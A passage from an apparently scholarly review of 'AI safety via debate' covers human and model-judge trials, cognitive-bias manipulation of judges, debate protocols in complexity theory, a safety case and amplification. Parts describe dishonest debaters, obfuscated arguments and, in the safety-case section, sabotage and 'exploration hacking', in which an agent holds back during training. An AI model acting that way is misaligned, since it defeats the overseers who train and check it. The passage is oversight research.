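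Bowman also explained that stories are a poor test of longer debates because the debaters quote a little more every turn, so the judge eventually has the whole story and can ignore the debate. His colleagues had therefore written a set of science questions that are difficult even for experts from other fields.

Bowman's version of debate is much less ambitious than the original in one respect. Irving, Christiano and Amodei wanted debate to work even when the full argument is far too long for anyone to read, and trusted the debaters to find the deciding point. Bowman did not want to rely on the debaters that much, so his judge confidently names a winner only after seeing a fully satisfactory case for the answer, and otherwise stays at 50–50. He accepted that this rules out questions where even the simplest correct argument is too complex for a human judge, and said that the original aim still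 had unsolved theoretical problems.

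## Later trials of debate with human and model judges

Most later trials of debate have used some version of the design Bowman described in 2023, in which only the debaters can read a story and software checks their quotations against it. Because the stories are fiction, the judge has to learn nearly everything about them from the debaters. The judge's accuracy therefore measures how well debate passes on knowledge the judge lacks.

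Most of these trials also compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single consultant who has read the story. The consultant argues for the right answer in half the sessions and the wrong one in the other half, and the judge doesn't know which. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* to represent a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the chatbot only learns to sound right. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy, although ordinary chatbots do not set out to defend a wrong answer half the time. A judge who believed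 every consultant would score 50%, so consultancy is a fairly weak baseline for debate.

### Human debaters, then language models

Michael and colleagues all worked at NYU. Bowman was also at Anthropic, and David Rein at Cohere, another AI company. Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges: twelve undergraduates from the university's debating team, six members of the research team and a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning. The questions came from the hardest part of QuALITY. After each round, the judge stated a probability for each of the two answers, then either asked for another round or stopped. The judge's score was log₂ p − 0.05t, where p is the final probability the judge gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The logarithm rewards judges for stating their real beliefs, and the penalty for continuing discourages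 them from prolonging a debate until the debaters have quoted the whole story.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Debates were shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies, and revealed only 3.5% of the story. Judges in consultancies scored −1.24 on average, worse than the −1 they would have scored by answering 50–50 at the start and stopping.

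In debates, an opponent helped the judge mainly by supplying evidence that a dishonest consultant would leave out. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge had failed to get the key passage from the consultant. In 46% of the debates that ended in a mistake, the honest debater had overlooked helpful evidence, and in a quarter the judge had stopped after one round. Michael and colleagues expect better debaters to make fewer of these mistakes, and better consultants to hide evidence more skilfully.

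Michael and colleagues also tried OpenAI's GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and found no benefit from debate. GPT-4 was poor at defending wrong answers. When it worked as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended the wrong answer and only 74% if it defended the right one. The ten-point difference with human debaters is also less secure than it might seem, because the team only developed consultancy in June 2023, four months after they began collecting debates, and the participants changed over that time.

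A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found a clear benefit from debate with language models as the debaters. Akbir Khan and three others were at University College London, and the rest were at Anthropic, the speech-recognition company Speechmatics and several safety organisations. Bowman and Perez, who had worked on the earlier language studies, were both on the team. The funders included a British research council, Anthropic and the Effective Ventures Fund.

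To make the debaters more persuasive, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument, and a model without access to the story picked the most convincing one. Debates lasted three rounds and were limited to 900 words. The human judges came from an annotation service and had practised for weeks. Khan and colleagues began with 30 and kept the 21 who agreed most with other judges and explained their verdicts best. These judges gave 953 verdicts in the final test.

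| Judges and debaters | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people (Michael and colleagues) | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| People judging GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| People judging GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| A language model judging GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Letting human judges ask questions during the debate made no difference to their accuracy, contrary to what Irving had concluded from OpenAI's two informal debates. The trials give mixed support to Bowman's plan to have judges name a winner only when they are confident. In Khan and colleagues' trial, judges who were at least 75% sure were right 94% of the time, but in the NYU trial, even judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

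The main finding concerns the 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so training debaters to win will make them honest. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among 20 debaters, made from four language models with different amounts of selection, and gave each an Elo rating, a score based on whom they beat, as in chess. Every debater won more often when defending the right answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher ratings. Judges were also more accurate when two copies of a highly rated debater argued with each other, but more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate.

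The results from Khan and colleagues are some of the best evidence for debate so far, but they come from selecting arguments, not from training models to win. The models had also already been trained to be honest, which may have made them worse at lying. Khan and colleagues add that without checked quotations, a debater could make up a plot in which the wrong answer was right. Like the pixels in the 2018 digit experiment, the quotations give the judge evidence that the debaters cannot fake.

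### A prize and a magazine article

ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, gave Khan and colleagues a Best Paper award in 2024 and a talk in a session on alignment. This was strong recognition from academic machine learning for debate, which was first proposed in an unreviewed preprint. In the abstract on the conference's website, Khan and colleagues write that debate "consistently helps" judges. They don't mention there that the evidence came from one set of questions about science fiction stories, though they name the task in the published paper's abstract.

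Debate reached general readers later that year in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*. The article explains the 2018 proposal, draws on an interview with Irving, and mentions his and Askell's call for research on how people judge arguments. It does not mention the prize, so the award may have had little to do with the coverage. Although the first author and three others were at a university, the article credits the results to "the AI startup Anthropic", so a reader would have come away thinking of debate as something AI companies do.

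The article did include an outside critic, Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at the Oxford Internet Institute. She objected that the test questions had clearly right or wrong answers, while many real questions need nuanced ones. Irving raised another problem. Debaters have to be better than the judge at something, and in these trials they only knew more about a text. Debate might work differently when the debaters are better at reasoning.

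### When the judge can see everything

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind had tested this a few months earlier in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (NeurIPS 2024). They used nine sets of questions and only language models as judges. In three sets, including QuALITY, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. In the other six, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and college-level science, everyone had the same information, and the judge was usually just a weaker model than the debaters. The second setup is closer to the one Irving, Christiano and Amodei designed debate for.

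Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. Compared with a judge who simply answered the question alone, the results were much less impressive. When the text was hidden, debate helped every judge except the weakest. But giving the judge the text helped more, even when the judge was a weak model. On the text-only questions where nothing was hidden, results depended on the judge:

- Gemma 7B, the weakest, did better alone.
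- GPT-3.5 did better with debate (p = 0.037).
- Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference (p = 0.1).
- Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself, did worse with debate.

Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle judges the most informative, because they were weaker than the debaters but could still follow them. With those judges, debate gave a small benefit or none. Khan and colleagues had found similar results in some limited tests without a hidden text. The large gains on QuALITY therefore seem to come mostly from both debaters quoting information that the judge needs and can't see. There is little evidence that debate helps a judge who already has the information and lacks only skill.

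The link between persuasiveness and truth was weaker too. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate when the text was hidden, but the other text questions showed no clear trend. Three rounds of debate were no better than one, which Kenton and colleagues take as a mildly bad sign, since rebuttal is supposed to make debate work. They remain optimistic, partly because they think current models have had plenty of practice answering questions but little judging debates.

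Consultancy is a low bar when the consultant must defend an answer it may not have chosen, so they also looked only at sessions in which it defended the answer it would have chosen itself. Such a consultant was right on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task, so a judge could do well just by agreeing with it. Judges were about equally convinced whether it was right or wrong. In debates where one side had picked its own answer and the other had to oppose it, judges noticed wrong answers much more often, but they also rejected more right ones. When the text was hidden from them, judges were more accurate overall with the single consultant. Which method is better depends on what the supervisor wants. For getting answers today, a consultant who is usually right may be enough. For training, debate looks safer, because approving a model's mistakes teaches it to repeat them.

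*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* addresses this concern with training. It compares the labels a weak judge gives a stronger model's answers after a debate, after a consultancy and after seeing the answer alone. It does not force the consultant to defend a falsehood.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges of science fiction questions have no stake in the answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei had worried in 2018 that people would believe whatever suited them, and Michael and colleagues listed strong prior views among the things they had not tested. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. The criteria for choosing the claims came partly from Irving and Askell's 2019 article. The team was mostly academic and led from the University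 of California, Los Angeles, with one author at Google and another, Julian Michael, by then at Scale AI. DARPA, a US defence research agency, paid for part of the work.

The researchers surveyed 650 people and picked 68 as judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical of them. The judges gave a verdict on a claim, heard either two copies of GPT-4o debate it or one copy argue for an assigned side (a consultancy), and then gave another verdict. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, across 448 consultancies.

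Most of the difference between the two methods came from judges with mainstream views. Their accuracy rose by about seven points after debate and fell by about seven after consultancy, often because a consultant talked them out of a correct verdict. When they started with the correct verdict and the consultant argued against it, only 39.5% still held it at the end. Sceptics gained seven points from debate and five from consultancy, and were 4.7 points more accurate after debates than after consultancies. The main text reports that this last difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.2), but a figure caption gives p < 0.01. The main text's value seems more plausible for such a small gap. The trial is good evidence that people with opinions can still learn from a debate, but weaker evidence that sceptics need an opposing debater in order to learn.

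*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also compares verdicts before and after, to separate the effect of debate from what judges already knew. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate (p = .028) but not after consultancy, where it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. However, the judges in the debate condition started about ten points lower, so they had more room to improve. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, but the data do not support this (p = 1.0).

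### Debaters who use manipulative styles

In October 2026, five researchers at Brown University, none of whom had worked on the earlier trials, published a more critical result. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a debater can win votes by how it argues, whichever side it is on. They present the study as a response to calls for research on human judgment, citing Irving and Askell's article, which had asked for this kind of experiment seven years earlier.

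Liu and colleagues took four short detective stories with known culprits. For each, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect whom many readers of the story had found guilty. The judges had not read the story. Each side described the case, made its accusation and then gave a rebuttal, six turns in all. The researchers then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four styles:

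- *Anchoring* moves information around so that the judge fixes on something that came up early.
- *Verbosity* makes the argument longer and adds another supporting reason.
- *Fallacy* uses bad logic, such as a false dilemma or a straw man.
- *Jargon* uses technical or legal language that adds nothing.

They made two versions of the dialogue for each combination of story, side and style, which gave 64 dialogues, and kept one plain dialogue per story, for a total of 68. They recruited 400 people online and excluded 31 who failed a comprehension check or read implausibly fast. Each of the remaining 369 judged one dialogue and could earn a 50-cent bonus by naming the real culprit.

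The analysis asks how the style changed the chance that a judge would side with the first speaker. Let X be +1 if the first speaker used a manipulative style, −1 if the second did and 0 if neither did. Liu and colleagues fitted

logit P(judge picks the first speaker) = α + βX,

where a positive β means that judges moved towards the side using the style. Converted to percentage points, the shift was 8.6, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2 (p = .002). Moving the style from one side to the other would therefore change a suspect's chance of being picked by about 17 points.

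The estimated effects of the individual styles were 11.1 points for verbosity, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. None was statistically significant alone, and there was no evidence that they differed from each other. Each estimate rests on only about a quarter of the judges who saw a manipulated dialogue, so individual styles may still have had an effect, but these data don't show which one to guard against. The verbosity manipulation also added a reason to the debater's argument, so part of its effect could be a legitimate response to a better case.

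The size of the effect depends heavily on how the researchers chose the dialogues. They showed each one to six language models and compared the models' verdicts with those on the plain version. They kept a dialogue only if at least one model moved towards the side using the style and none moved away, and otherwise generated it again. This selection doesn't make the result spurious, because models did the screening and the human judges could still have ignored the style. But 8.6 points is the effect of jargon or padding that had already swayed a model, and the average effect of such language in ordinary debates is probably smaller. However, a debater trained to win would also keep whatever worked on its judge, over many more attempts, so the screened dialogues may be the more realistic sample for the future systems that debate is meant for.

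A more serious problem is that the other side's turns stayed the same as in the plain dialogue. That side was still rebutting the original argument, so it could not point out fallacies or jargon that the rewrite had added. In the 2018 proposal, the opponent is the main protection against such tricks. Liu and colleagues showed that judges do not reliably see through them on their own, but did not test whether an opponent who notices a trick can undo its effect. One result hints that pointing out the trick might help. The 88 judges who correctly said which side had used a manipulative style picked that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. But they answered that question after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side manipulative because they had already rejected it.

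Liu and colleagues also report that judges were more accurate when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63% against 41%), which they attribute to speaking order. But the order was fixed within each of the four stories, with that side speaking first in two and second in the other two, so the difference could mean that two of the mysteries were easier. Having only four stories also makes the main result less certain than its interval suggests, because the interval reflects variation among judges and not among mysteries.

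### Persuasion and truth

The positive trials and the Brown study disagree less than their titles suggest. Khan and colleagues made *both* debaters more persuasive and found that the honest one gained more. Liu and colleagues made one debater more manipulative and found that it gained votes whether or not it was honest. Both findings can be true. In the 2018 proposal the debaters are copies of the same model, so the honest one can use any trick the liar can, and the effects might cancel out. The danger would be a trick that works better for liars, and Liu and colleagues' pooled result doesn't show whether the tricks they tested do. Even tricks that cancel out would make verdicts depend more on style and less on evidence, which would give the models a noisier training signal.

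The judges were also very different. Khan and colleagues kept the best of a group who had practised for weeks, while Liu and colleagues' participants had one practice round. The figures from Brown suggest that judges there were right only slightly more than half the time, far below the 84% and 88% of the earlier trials. This fits Irving and Askell's guess that debate helps only judges above some threshold of ability, though the detective stories may have been harder. A trial that gave the same debates to practised and unpractised judges would help settle which explanation is right.

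Some researchers would rather depend less on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that adversarial persuasion demands too much of weak judges, and proposes that the models work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that the judge can check. This is close to the original design of debate, in which the judge settles only one small point. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their judges instead read the whole exchange and decided which side had the better case overall. The judges in the other trials did the same.

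That difference limits how much anyone can conclude from these trials about supervising work far too large for a person to check. The case for using debate on such work still rests mostly on mathematical arguments.

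## Debate as a problem for game theory and complexity theory

The 2018 analogy with complexity classes turned a hope about debate into a claim that theorists could prove, refine or refute. They could also drop its idealised assumptions one at a time.

### When the true answer wins

Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey were among the first to analyse debate using game theory. Both worked at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre close to the safety community, and Kovařík also worked at the Czech Technical University. Their paper, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, models a debate as a game in which both debaters see a question and a randomly chosen state of the world. Each debater commits to an answer, they take turns making arguments, and the judge can check one fact before dividing the reward between them. The paper calls a debate *truth-promoting*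 if the winning answer is correct whenever both sides play as well as possible.

To get results, they simplify this to "feature debate". The world is a list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and the question asks for the value of some function f of those features. An argument can only reveal one feature. Debaters never lie about a feature, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it. After each debater has made N arguments, the judge works out f̂, the expected value of f given everything revealed so far. If the debaters answered a₁ and a₂, the first one receives

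u₁ = |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|.

This rewards a debater for being closer than the opponent to what the judge ends up believing, which may not be the truth.

The debate is truth-promoting if f depends on at most N features, because an honest debater can reveal all of them without help. With even one more feature, the error can be as large as 1, the maximum, and for some questions it averages ½.

For example, suppose a transit plan passes only if it is legal, affordable and safe, and it is all three. The judge gives each condition an independent probability of ½, so she starts with a ⅛ probability that the plan passes. The honest debater answers 1 (it passes) and reveals one of these three facts per turn. The liar answers 0 and spends every turn on irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the trains.

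| Arguments per debater | Judge's final belief that the plan passes | Honest debater's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¼ | −½ |
| 2 | ½ | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

If each debater makes only one argument, the liar wins without saying anything false. Either debater's best answer would be ¼, since the judge will believe it.

Debate fails in different ways on other questions. If the question is whether an odd number of features are true, the judge stays at 50–50 until she has seen the last one, so if the debate is too short to reveal every feature, the best answer is always ½, which is wrong. A debater can also stall by revealing an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely fix. The opponent has to use a turn to reveal the fix, and with enough such problems the debate runs out of time.

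Debate is more promising when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, as when someone weighs the pros and cons of a car. Each side then presents its strongest evidence, and the judge's error depends only on the difference between what the two sides had no time to present. If the unpresented evidence balances, even a short debate gives the right answer. Kovařík and Carey also suggest a practical test. If swapping the debaters' speaking order changes their rewards a lot, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting.

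Debaters in the model cannot make a large claim, such as "the budget adds up", and then defend whichever part the opponent attacks. Kovařík and Carey think such claims are probably critical to debate's success. Their negative results therefore apply mainly to debates that consist only of evidence, like the 2018 pixel game or the NYU experiment with quoted sentences. The results are much less informative about a debate that narrows down to one disputed figure.

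### An honest debater with limited time

PSPACE includes problems that could take an exponential number of steps to solve, perhaps 2¹⁰⁰ for a question only 100 bits long. In the 2018 proof, the honest debater may have to carry out all of those steps. No real AI system could do this, and if both debaters have limited computing power, the dishonest one might have the advantage.

In "Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate", which appeared at ICML in 2024, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require that the honest debater need little more work than it takes to solve the problem, and that the judge need far less. They took the idea from research on checking computations done by an untrusted computer. They couldn't simply reuse that field's theorems, because some of them fail when a computation can consult a "black box", which gives answers without showing how it reached them. Human judgement is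 a black box in this sense. Brown-Cohen and colleagues get around this difficulty by making two debaters compete.

In the simplest version, debater A claims that a computation ends in "yes" and gives its state at the halfway point. Debater B says which half contains a mistake, A gives the state at the midpoint of that half, and they repeat this until one step is left, which the judge checks. A computation of about a million steps takes about 20 rounds.

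People often disagree about individual steps, so the main protocol works with probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a researcher who asks an AI system to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. One of the instructions is to leave out studies with clear flaws, which is a matter of judgement. The debate then goes as follows:

1. Debater A carries out the instructions step by step, giving a probability for each outcome. For example, A might say that three-quarters of human raters would call a certain study flawed.
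2. The two debaters jointly produce a random number that neither controls, and use it with A's probability to decide how the step turns out.
3. Debater B either accepts the step or stops the debate and disputes it.
4. If B stops the debate, the judge puts that one question to human raters. A wins if their answers are close enough to the stated probability, and otherwise B wins.
5. If B never objects, A's final answer stands.

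For a task of T steps, the honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than T, and the number of questions for human raters doesn't grow with T. The correct side wins at least 60% of the time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes an error less likely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked this theorem with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

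These guarantees depend on K, which measures how sensitive the final answer is to small shifts in human judgement. If every judgement shifts by up to one percentage point, the probability of the final answer may shift by up to K points. The number of questions raters must answer grows with K², so the method saves effort only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

The number of human judgements needed to settle one disputed step does not grow, but it is very large. With the constants in the published protocol and K = 1, it is 192 × 150² × ln 100, or about 20 million. Nobody could run the protocol as written, although the proof was not designed to keep this number small, and the version in Lean uses different constants.

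The theorem also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately, that those judgements may be noisy but are not systematically wrong about certain questions, and that a person with enough time can check the whole argument. The last assumption makes the result much less ambitious than the 2018 proposal. In their conference slides, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list biased judges and obfuscated arguments as problems for future work.

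### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments in a forum post in 2020, after the problem appeared in OpenAI's debates between people. In such an argument, a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into parts so difficult that neither side can tell which part is wrong.

Suppose, for example, that x is the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows both debaters that x isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. Alice claims that x is prime anyway. She divides the numbers that could be its smaller factor into ten ranges and says that each range contains no factor. Nine of her ten claims are true. To win under the older rules, Bob has to pick the false one, which he can't do reliably without factoring x. He will probably pick a true claim and lose, even though both of them know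 that Alice is lying.

The doubly-efficient protocol avoids the problem by making the first debater write out the full argument. For a large program, that would mean documenting why every part of the code works. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to keep the shortcut of following only one line of argument. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw. He only gives a probability that each part is true. Alice then picks one part and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate moves to that part, and human judgement settles the last round. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she gets the direction right, and loses if she gets it wrong.

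In the example, Bob can say that x is certainly not prime and that each range has a 90% chance of containing no factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either. If she picks a range at random and says that Bob's 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. Splitting the range again doesn't help her, because Bob's probabilities get even closer to the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, in general, Bob can use moderately more computing power than Alice to find probabilities that she cannot, on average, tell from the truth.

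This creates a new difficulty for an honest Alice, because Bob can undermine a good argument by slightly doubting many of its parts. Her argument therefore has to be *stable*, meaning that if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ should be small. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, which gives ρ = 4 however many studies there are. But a conclusion that needs all ten of its parts to be true has ρ = 10. The protocol therefore works better for questions where a lot of evidence supports the same answer than for those that need a long chain of essential steps. If Alice has only an unstable argument for a true answer, the protocol safely but unhelpfully rejects it.

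An honest Alice with a stable argument that goes d levels deep can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. A dishonest Alice can expect at most that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error term. So developers could in principle tell from her average payoff whether training had worked. But with ρ = 4 and five levels, the honest Alice's minimum expected payoff is 1/4,096, while a single round can pay up to 1. Such a weak signal might be hard to train on. The bound on Bob's computing power also contains a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of parts at each level. This factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten.

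The first version of the paper, written by the same three people as the doubly-efficient paper, contained an error in its main theorem caused by its definition of stability. Lijie Chen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of the University of Texas at Austin found and repaired the error, and are co-authors of the July 2026 revision. This is some of the clearest evidence that academics outside the laboratories worked closely with the theory, since finding a subtle error in a definition requires careful reading.

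### How much the judge has to read

The newest work in this line is about how little of a debate the judge needs to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* defines *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits a judge can read, in the question and the transcript together, and still be sure of reaching the right verdict. The transcript itself can be much longer.

The main theorem is that this number grows only with the logarithm of the length n of the question for every problem that debate can efficiently decide, and for no others. In symbols,

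PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)},

where "/poly" means that the judge may also use a fixed set of notes, of reasonable length, for each question length. The method is a form of cross-examination. After the debate, Alice writes out every step of the calculation that the judge would have made to reach a verdict. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, then three more bits to check that step. If the calculation has m steps, she reads log₂ m + 3 bits in total.

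According to the paper's conclusion, a question of a million bits needs about 20 queries, however complex the problem is. This seems to be the best case, since the formula gives 23 queries for a calculation with a million steps and 43 for one with a trillion. Even 43 is very few, but each query reads only one bit, and the result doesn't show how long a person would need to judge a claim in ordinary language. The theorem also returns to assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power, an assumption the 2023 paper had worked to remove. The later paper leaves open whether the result holds for realistic debaters.

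Some of the paper's other results could interest a theorist who doesn't care about AI. Proving that a certain kind of ordinary problem needs at least log₂ n + 6 queries would also prove that any circuit solving that problem needs at least 8n logic gates. The best proven bound for an explicit problem of this kind is about 5n, so this would be a breakthrough on an old question.

Two of the paper's authors are at Google DeepMind and two, including Irving, are at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The other two are Ilan Newman of the University of Haifa and Mario Szegedy of Rutgers University. Szegedy helped prove the PCP theorem, one of the most famous results in complexity theory. The paper has only seven references, one of which is the forum post by Barnes and Christiano that introduced cross-examination to AI debate.

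### Older proofs and newer networks

Complexity theorists had studied similar games long before 2018. In an *interactive proof*, introduced in 1985, a weak but trustworthy verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying. Brown-Cohen and colleagues trace the version with competing provers to 1981 work that used different terms and to a 1997 paper by Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian. Machine-learning researchers who wanted one network to check another could therefore start from this literature without needing the debate paper.

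*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) trains one network to convince another, and compares this game most directly with the kind of proof that defines the class NP. It contrasts its method, which has only one prover, with debate. Hammond and Adam-Day, computer scientists at Oxford, generalise prover-verifier games in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), drawing on the 1985 work on interactive proofs. Their verifier is a network that learns from labelled examples how to question the provers, and they test it on a graph puzzle and on checking computer code.

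"Neural Interactive Proofs", by Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day, compares seven methods, including the 2018 debate proposal and four of their own. They rate debate as theoretically stronger than the original prover-verifier game, since it reaches PSPACE instead of NP, but note that Irving, Christiano and Amodei had tried it only on very simple problems. One of their new methods, which also uses two provers, reaches the larger class NEXP. They make substantive use of the debate paper by formalising its proposal and measuring it against alternatives. But their work is based on the older theory of interactive proofs, and they could probably have written most of it without the debate paper. They share its aim of making AI systems safer.

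Work on debate protocols has depended heavily on Irving, who co-wrote three of the four papers discussed here that prove theorems mainly about AI debate. Neither the doubly-efficient paper nor the 2026 paper on judge effort cites the fourth, by Kovařík and Carey. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the earlier theory of debate protocols as mainly the original proposal and their own 2023 paper, though Chen and colleagues also published work in 2023 on how systems could learn to play debate-like games. Neither Christiano nor Amodei co-wrote any of the later papers, though Christiano contributed ideas through his forum posts with Barnes.

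In 2023 Irving and his two co-authors were all at DeepMind, but by 2026 he had published with theorists from four universities in the United States and Israel. Academics have come to this subject mostly by joining an original author's projects, and there is little sign so far of university groups proving theorems about debate without Irving.

### A safety case that asks for proofs

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute gave theorists a more practical reason to work on debate. Buhl, Irving and two co-authors sketched a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. They imagine an AI company that uses an agent for its own research. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours, sends back something like a research paper, and is then reset. The company has to show that the agent won't sabotage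 the research.

The argument needs four claims to hold:

- Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
- An agent that plays this well gives correct answers nearly all the time.
- Continued training keeps its error rate low while it is in use.
- The few remaining errors cannot add up to a disaster.

Buhl and colleagues believe their safety case sketch is the first whose central evidence is theory about a training method rather than test results. They ask for a proof that debaters with realistic computing power can play the game well, and another that a single debate gives nearly the same answer as a vast imaginary debate in which the two sides explore every argument and human judges rule on each one. Trials with human and model judges couldn't establish the second claim, because nobody could run the imaginary debate for comparison.

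The sketch relied on prover-estimator debate before the protocol was published, and the first published proof contained the error that Chen, Li and Xun later repaired. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to show that real research questions are stable, so the sketch leaves that piece of evidence blank. They would like a protocol that doesn't need stability. They would also like one that, unlike prover-estimator debate, catches a debater who defines the same word differently in different parts of an argument.

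A theorem about optimal play is also of little use if training never produces it. An agent might avoid trying certain winning arguments during training so that they aren't reinforced. Buhl and colleagues call this "exploration hacking" and have no reliable way to rule it out. Their list of open problems gives academic theorists clear questions to work on, but it comes from an institute where Irving was working at the time, so it is not independent evidence that others had come to see debate as important.

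## Amplification and the study of question decomposition

Researchers can study debate by recruiting people or proving theorems, but they have to train a model to study iterated amplification. What Christiano and colleagues gave them to work with therefore mattered.

### Code that came with a warning

Christiano and Shlegeris released the code for their five puzzles under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, but told readers not to expect it to run. They did not intend it for reproducing the results or plan to maintain it. William Saunders, who was at the University of Toronto in 2019, and Richard Möhn later got it working. Saunders added a logic task and the option of a different neural network. Möhn ran a very small version on an ordinary computer, where it reached nearly perfect accuracy on the permutation puzzle after about 4,000 training steps, which took roughly 25 minutes.

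Möhn wanted to know what happens when the human overseer makes mistakes. In the 2018 experiments a hand-written program split the questions, so human error never came up. He made this program fail some of the time to see whether repeated rounds of training would multiply the errors or reduce them. In *Announcing the Farlamp project*, he also planned to adapt the code to reinforcement learning and write a paper. The one encouraging result in his first experiment report, which he shared on LessWrong, was that the model became more reliable than the error-prone overseer and helpers it was learning to imitate. He wrote that the other results either confirmed that he understood the code or were useless because of his mistakes. He left alignment research in 2020, and no paper seems to have followed.

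Möhn's project made substantive use of the amplification paper, but it is weak evidence of academic interest because Christiano funded it and Möhn reported it to the safety community.

Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019) tried to recruit machine-learning researchers to work on amplification. *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* described three projects that others could take on, about school mathematics, imitating the steps of a computer program, and deciding how much computation a question deserves. ("Distillation" is the step in which the model trains on the combined answers.) Owain Evans was at Oxford and Andreas Stuhlmüller at Ought, an organisation that ran its own experiments on decomposition with people. They knew of only one paper that had implemented the method, by Christiano and colleagues. They weren't working on the projects themselves and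 hoped to find collaborators. Under the forum announcement, *Machine Learning Projects on IDA* (2019), a reader asked to hear from anyone who took on a project or decided against it, but no such follow-up has been found.

Evans and colleagues thought that amplification would attract the wider field if it solved a problem that other methods could not. Their own projects were not primarily meant to do that. For school mathematics, they suggested starting with an algorithm that splits up the problems, and warned that a network trained this way will probably not beat the algorithm if it is already efficient. A student could have learned a lot from such a project without producing a result that other researchers would notice.

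### What amplification does with 384 × 19

Evans and colleagues explain the method with a multiplication problem. Suppose a model can add large numbers, multiply single digits and multiply by ten, and has learned from people how to split a product into easier ones. It could work out 384 × 19 like this:

384 × 19 = 300 × 19 + 84 × 19

= (300 × 10 + 300 × 9) + (80 × 19 + 4 × 19)

= (3,000 + 2,700) + (1,520 + 76)

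= 7,296.

It would keep splitting products such as 80 × 19 until it reached ones it could already answer. So far this is only question decomposition, which schoolchildren also use.

Amplification then trains the model on the pair "384 × 19" and "7,296" until it can give the answer in one step. Without this training, the model would have to split every problem from scratch, which soon takes too much computation because the number of smaller questions can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

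Finally, the cycle repeats. Once the model can do products of this size directly, it can use them as parts of bigger ones, such as 79,332 × 2,927. Möhn was studying the danger that errors spread this way, since no one ever checks the model's answers with a calculator. If the model answered 1,420 for 80 × 19, it would train on 7,196 as the answer to the original question, and larger products that relied on that answer would be wrong too.

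Evans and colleagues did not build this multiplier, and they expected a small, simple network to fail at multiplication even if it learned from correct answers. Training the network on its own answers would generally make learning even harder. They hoped for something more like AlphaZero, whose network copies its search imperfectly but still plays extremely well.

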